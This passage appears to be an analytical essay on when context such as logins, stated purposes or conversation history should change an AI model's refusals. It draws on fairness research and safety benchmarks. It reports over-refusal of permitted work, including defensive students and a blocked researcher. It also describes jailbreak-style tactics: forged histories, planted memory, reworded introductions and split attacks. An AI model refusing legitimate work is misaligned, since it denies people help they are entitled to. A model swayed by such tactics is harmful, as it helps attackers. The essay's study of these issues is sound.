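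Garg and colleagues penalized toxicity classifiers for changing their scores when an identity term changed, but for some sentences the score should change. "That's so gay" is a common insult on internet forums and "That's so straight" isn't, so a good classifier should score them differently. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals.

Many toxic comments are toxic only because of the group they name, whereas a harmless comment usually stays harmless when the group changes. In one study, researchers therefore trained a classifier with a penalty for changing its score when identity terms were swapped, but applied the penalty only to harmless comments. The exemption for toxic comments didn't work. Swapping terms in toxic comments changed the score by an average of 0.241 for a classifier trained without the penalty, 0.010 with the penalty on all comments, and still only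 0.029 with the penalty on harmless ones. The classifier had learned to represent the identity terms almost identically, and it used the same representations when it read toxic comments.

Developers who train a model to ignore some contexts could run into the same difficulty. A model that learns to ignore a user's unverified claim to work for the security firm might also start to ignore the login that proves it.

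### Safety tests in which context should count

*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people judge a request differently when they know its context. The dataset has 450 harmful-looking requests, each in a safe and an unsafe context, with about 21 raters for each of the 900 items (Stanford AIMS Lab, *CASE-Bench* page). Context had a large effect on the raters' judgments. Models often disagreed with the raters, and commercial models disagreed especially in safe contexts, which suggests wrongful refusals. However, the raters judged a description of the context, while a deployed model often has only the user's unverified claims about it.

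Sometimes the person at risk is the user. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) defines one type of unsafe answer as an answer that is safe for the general population but risky for a particular group of users. The fasting plan is an example. In these cases, a model can usually believe what users say about themselves, because someone who falsely claimed to take insulin would only get less help.

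In other cases, an organization's rules determine who may have an answer. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury et al., 2025) tested models that turn questions into database queries, under rules about which roles may read which tables and columns. The model should answer a question for one role and refuse the same question for another, so a model that ignored the role would fail. A separate step that checked each query against the rules let fewer forbidden queries through. Fine-tuning the model on the permissions gave a better balance between safety and usefulness.

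### Invariance to everything else

These cases suggest a weaker goal, *conditional invariance*. The developer lists the contexts that may affect an answer and requires invariance to all others. Write a for the part of the context on the list, such as a database role, and u for the rest, such as a role-play or a polite tone. The condition is

f(X(a, u)) = f(X(a, u′))

for every request, every a, and every pair u and u′. With nothing on the list, this is full counterfactual invariance. With everything on it, the condition requires nothing. Each item on the list also gives the model one more legitimate reason to change its answer, so a tester has to hold the listed contexts fixed when comparing two prompts.

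Some contexts clearly shouldn't change the answer. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, sent 50 ambiguous cybersecurity questions to eight models in three ways. The models fully complied 75.3% of the time with no earlier conversation, 57.8% after a forged history in which the assistant had twice refused the same question, and 81.0% after a forged history of acceptance. Whoever writes the prompt can forge the history, and a rule that rewards a forged acceptance helps attackers, even if repeating a refused question is arguably a weak sign of bad intent. In a smaller control, compliance was 42% after a forged refusal and 68% after the assistant had accepted an unrelated task, though accepting an unrelated task is no evidence about the question.

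A chatbot's memory of a user can also mislead it. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) introduces a benchmark that adds harmless chats about a user's life to the chatbot's memory, then makes harmful requests that fit the user's background. The model may treat these requests as legitimate because the history makes them look natural, but even a true history may have no bearing on whether a request is harmful.

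### A purpose that the user states

It is harder to decide whether a user's stated purpose should change the answer. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, asked five models to build tasks that were secretly impossible. The user planned to give the tasks to another AI model and collect the most severe examples of distress in its output. Three versions of the request differed in one sentence. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 17% of the time when the user gave no purpose beyond curiosity, 15% when the user added that the results might inform future research, and 51% when the user said that the request was not for research. For Kimi K3, the rates were 13%, 18% and 55%. The other three models never refused more than 10% of the time. These rates also count as refusals the cases in which the model removed the harmful core of the request and said so.

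The experiment shows a use of context that many people would defend, though it doesn't show that the refusals prevented any harm, because it is uncertain whether an AI model can be harmed in this way. If the distress matters at all, useful research might justify causing it, but idle curiosity probably wouldn't. Opus 4.8 never refused a similar request that described the work as an experiment on emotional instability.

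The same study also found an effect of context that is much harder to defend. In one test, Opus 4.8 shared resources with another agent 51% of the time when that agent was GPT-5.5 labeled "Opus 4.8", but 15% of the time when that agent was Opus 4.8 labeled "GPT-5.5".

In the distress experiment, Opus 4.8 also refused hardly less often when the user mentioned research, but much more often when the user disclaimed it. A developer might want this pattern, because people who want help have a reason to invent a good purpose but no reason to invent a bad one. Under a rule that let a stated purpose make a model stricter but never more lenient, attackers would gain nothing by lying. They could still avoid the stricter treatment by not stating a purpose, and the rule would penalize users for being candid.

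Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, would leave stated purposes out of the decision. They gave three leading models two requests for the same actions with different opening words, and all three refused one and complied with the other. The actions were to search a company's cloud storage for passwords, download the files and delete the logs. They propose judging a request by

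- how much of an attack the answer would complete;
- how much harm the attack could do;
- how much expertise the answer provides;
- how much it would help defenders;
- how often legitimate users make such requests.

Judging requests by their content would stop an attacker from getting a different answer merely by changing the introduction. In Linder and colleagues' example, the compliant answer looks like the mistake, since stealing passwords and deleting logs is suspicious under any introduction. But this approach still depends partly on context. Legitimate users ask about port scanning far more often in a security firm than in a public chat, so the last criterion depends on where the request comes from. Linder and colleagues also acknowledge that attackers can split an attack into small requests that look harmless on their own. A system can detect this only by considering the earlier requests,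 which are also context.

### A typed claim and a verified login

In the running example, the port-scanning question is harmful 10% of the time in the workspace and 40% of the time in the chat. If a missed harm is again four times as bad as a wrongful refusal, a model should refuse only when the chance of harm is above 20%, so it should answer a user who has logged in to the workspace. The 10% already accounts for malicious employees and stolen passwords.

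Now suppose that someone in the public chat merely types that they are writing from the workspace. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the question is harmful become

(0.40/0.60) × P(claim | harmful)/P(claim | harmless)

A user's claim to work at the firm lowers the odds of a harmful purpose only if honest users make the claim at a higher rate than dishonest ones. Of 100 people who ask the question in the chat, 40 have harmful purposes and 60 don't. Suppose that 12 of the 60 honest users are employees who haven't logged in, and that all 12 say they work at the firm. The claim then lowers the odds only if fewer than 8 of the 40 dishonest users make it too.

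| Who is asking | Harmful | Harmless | Chance of harm | Better decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 users with a verified login | 10 | 90 | 10% | Answer |
| Chat users who make the claim, 2 of them lying | 2 | 12 | 14% | Answer |
| Chat users who make the claim, 8 of them lying | 8 | 12 | 40% | Refuse |
| Chat users who make the claim, 40 of them lying | 40 | 12 | 77% | Refuse |

With two liars, believing the claim is a good policy. With eight, the claim carries no information, because the chance of harm when a user makes it is the same as for the chat as a whole. With more than eight, the claim is evidence against the user. Users can choose their context, so believing the claim would encourage more of them to lie, and the policy would stop working once more than three did.

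Some models seem to have treated claims of permission as a bad sign. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students, all with permission, defend computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned this permission or the competition, and 11.6% of the others. Students may have mentioned permission mainly when they asked for something sensitive, but that can't fully explain the gap, because removing the mention from the same requests cut refusals to 13.7%. The overall rates imply that only about 6% of the prompts contained such a mention, so the drop amounts to about 11 fewer refusals. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate these statements with jailbreaks.

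Ignoring typed claims makes lying pointless, but it also means refusing the 12 honest employees. Verifying their claims would make it possible to help them. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) announced a program that gives people more help with cybersecurity once they have verified their identity. It illustrates the need for this with a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from someone who wants to fix them or from someone who wants to exploit them. OpenAI now calls the program Daybreak Access, with tiers named Blue and Red.

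Verified users are still not allowed to steal data, create malware or test systems without authorization. The running example shows why a developer might keep such limits. Verification lowers the chance of harm from 40% to 10%, which changes the best decision only when a missed harm is between 1.5 and 9 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Below that range the model should answer everyone, and above it the model should refuse even verified users.

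Verification also excludes honest people who can't get verified. In *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a researcher complains that blocks interrupt ordinary work such as debugging code and summarizing results. The block messages suggest applying for trusted access, which the researcher thought was available only in the United States. This is one person's account, but any scheme that relies on identity checks or employers will be harder for students, hobbyists and people in countries it doesn't cover to use.

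### Why mathematics cannot supply the list

Fairness researchers have long disagreed about which explanations for a gap between groups are legitimate. A standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university admitted a larger share of men than of women, mainly because more women applied to departments that rejected most applicants. If the choice of department is a legitimate explanation, the fair comparison is between men and women who applied to the same department. A critic could reply that earlier discrimination had influenced those choices, or that the university gave too few places to the fields women preferred. If so, comparing within departments would hide the unfairness.

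Garg and colleagues describe a method called path-specific counterfactual fairness, in which researchers specify which uses of identity are acceptable. In the admissions example, they could allow sex to affect admission through the choice of department but in no other way. They can then calculate the consequences of that choice, but they can't make the choice from the data alone. Hardt, Price and Srebro showed that criteria based only on groups, outcomes and decisions can't separate some reasonable uses of identity from unreasonable ones.

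Suppose that 10% of questions from users with a workspace login are harmful, and that the same is true of questions in polished, formal English. Using either clue to decide when to refuse would improve accuracy equally. Many people would accept a rule based on the login but object to one that refuses harmless questions more often when the writer has had less schooling or is still learning English. The percentages are identical, so they can't explain this difference. Measurements can show how well a context predicts harm and how often attackers fake it, but they can't settle how many honest users it is acceptable to turn away to stop one attacker.

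Different people decide when context should change the answer. CASE-Bench uses the majority view of its raters, Linder and colleagues relied on cybersecurity experts, and OpenAI sets its own policy. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) proposes criteria for which hacking tasks an AI agent should refuse. In its tests of eight leading models on attacks against websites and web applications, only GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex refused a meaningful share of the tasks. The other six refused almost none, and a model that never refuses satisfies conditional invariance regardless of which contextual factors are allowed to change the answer.
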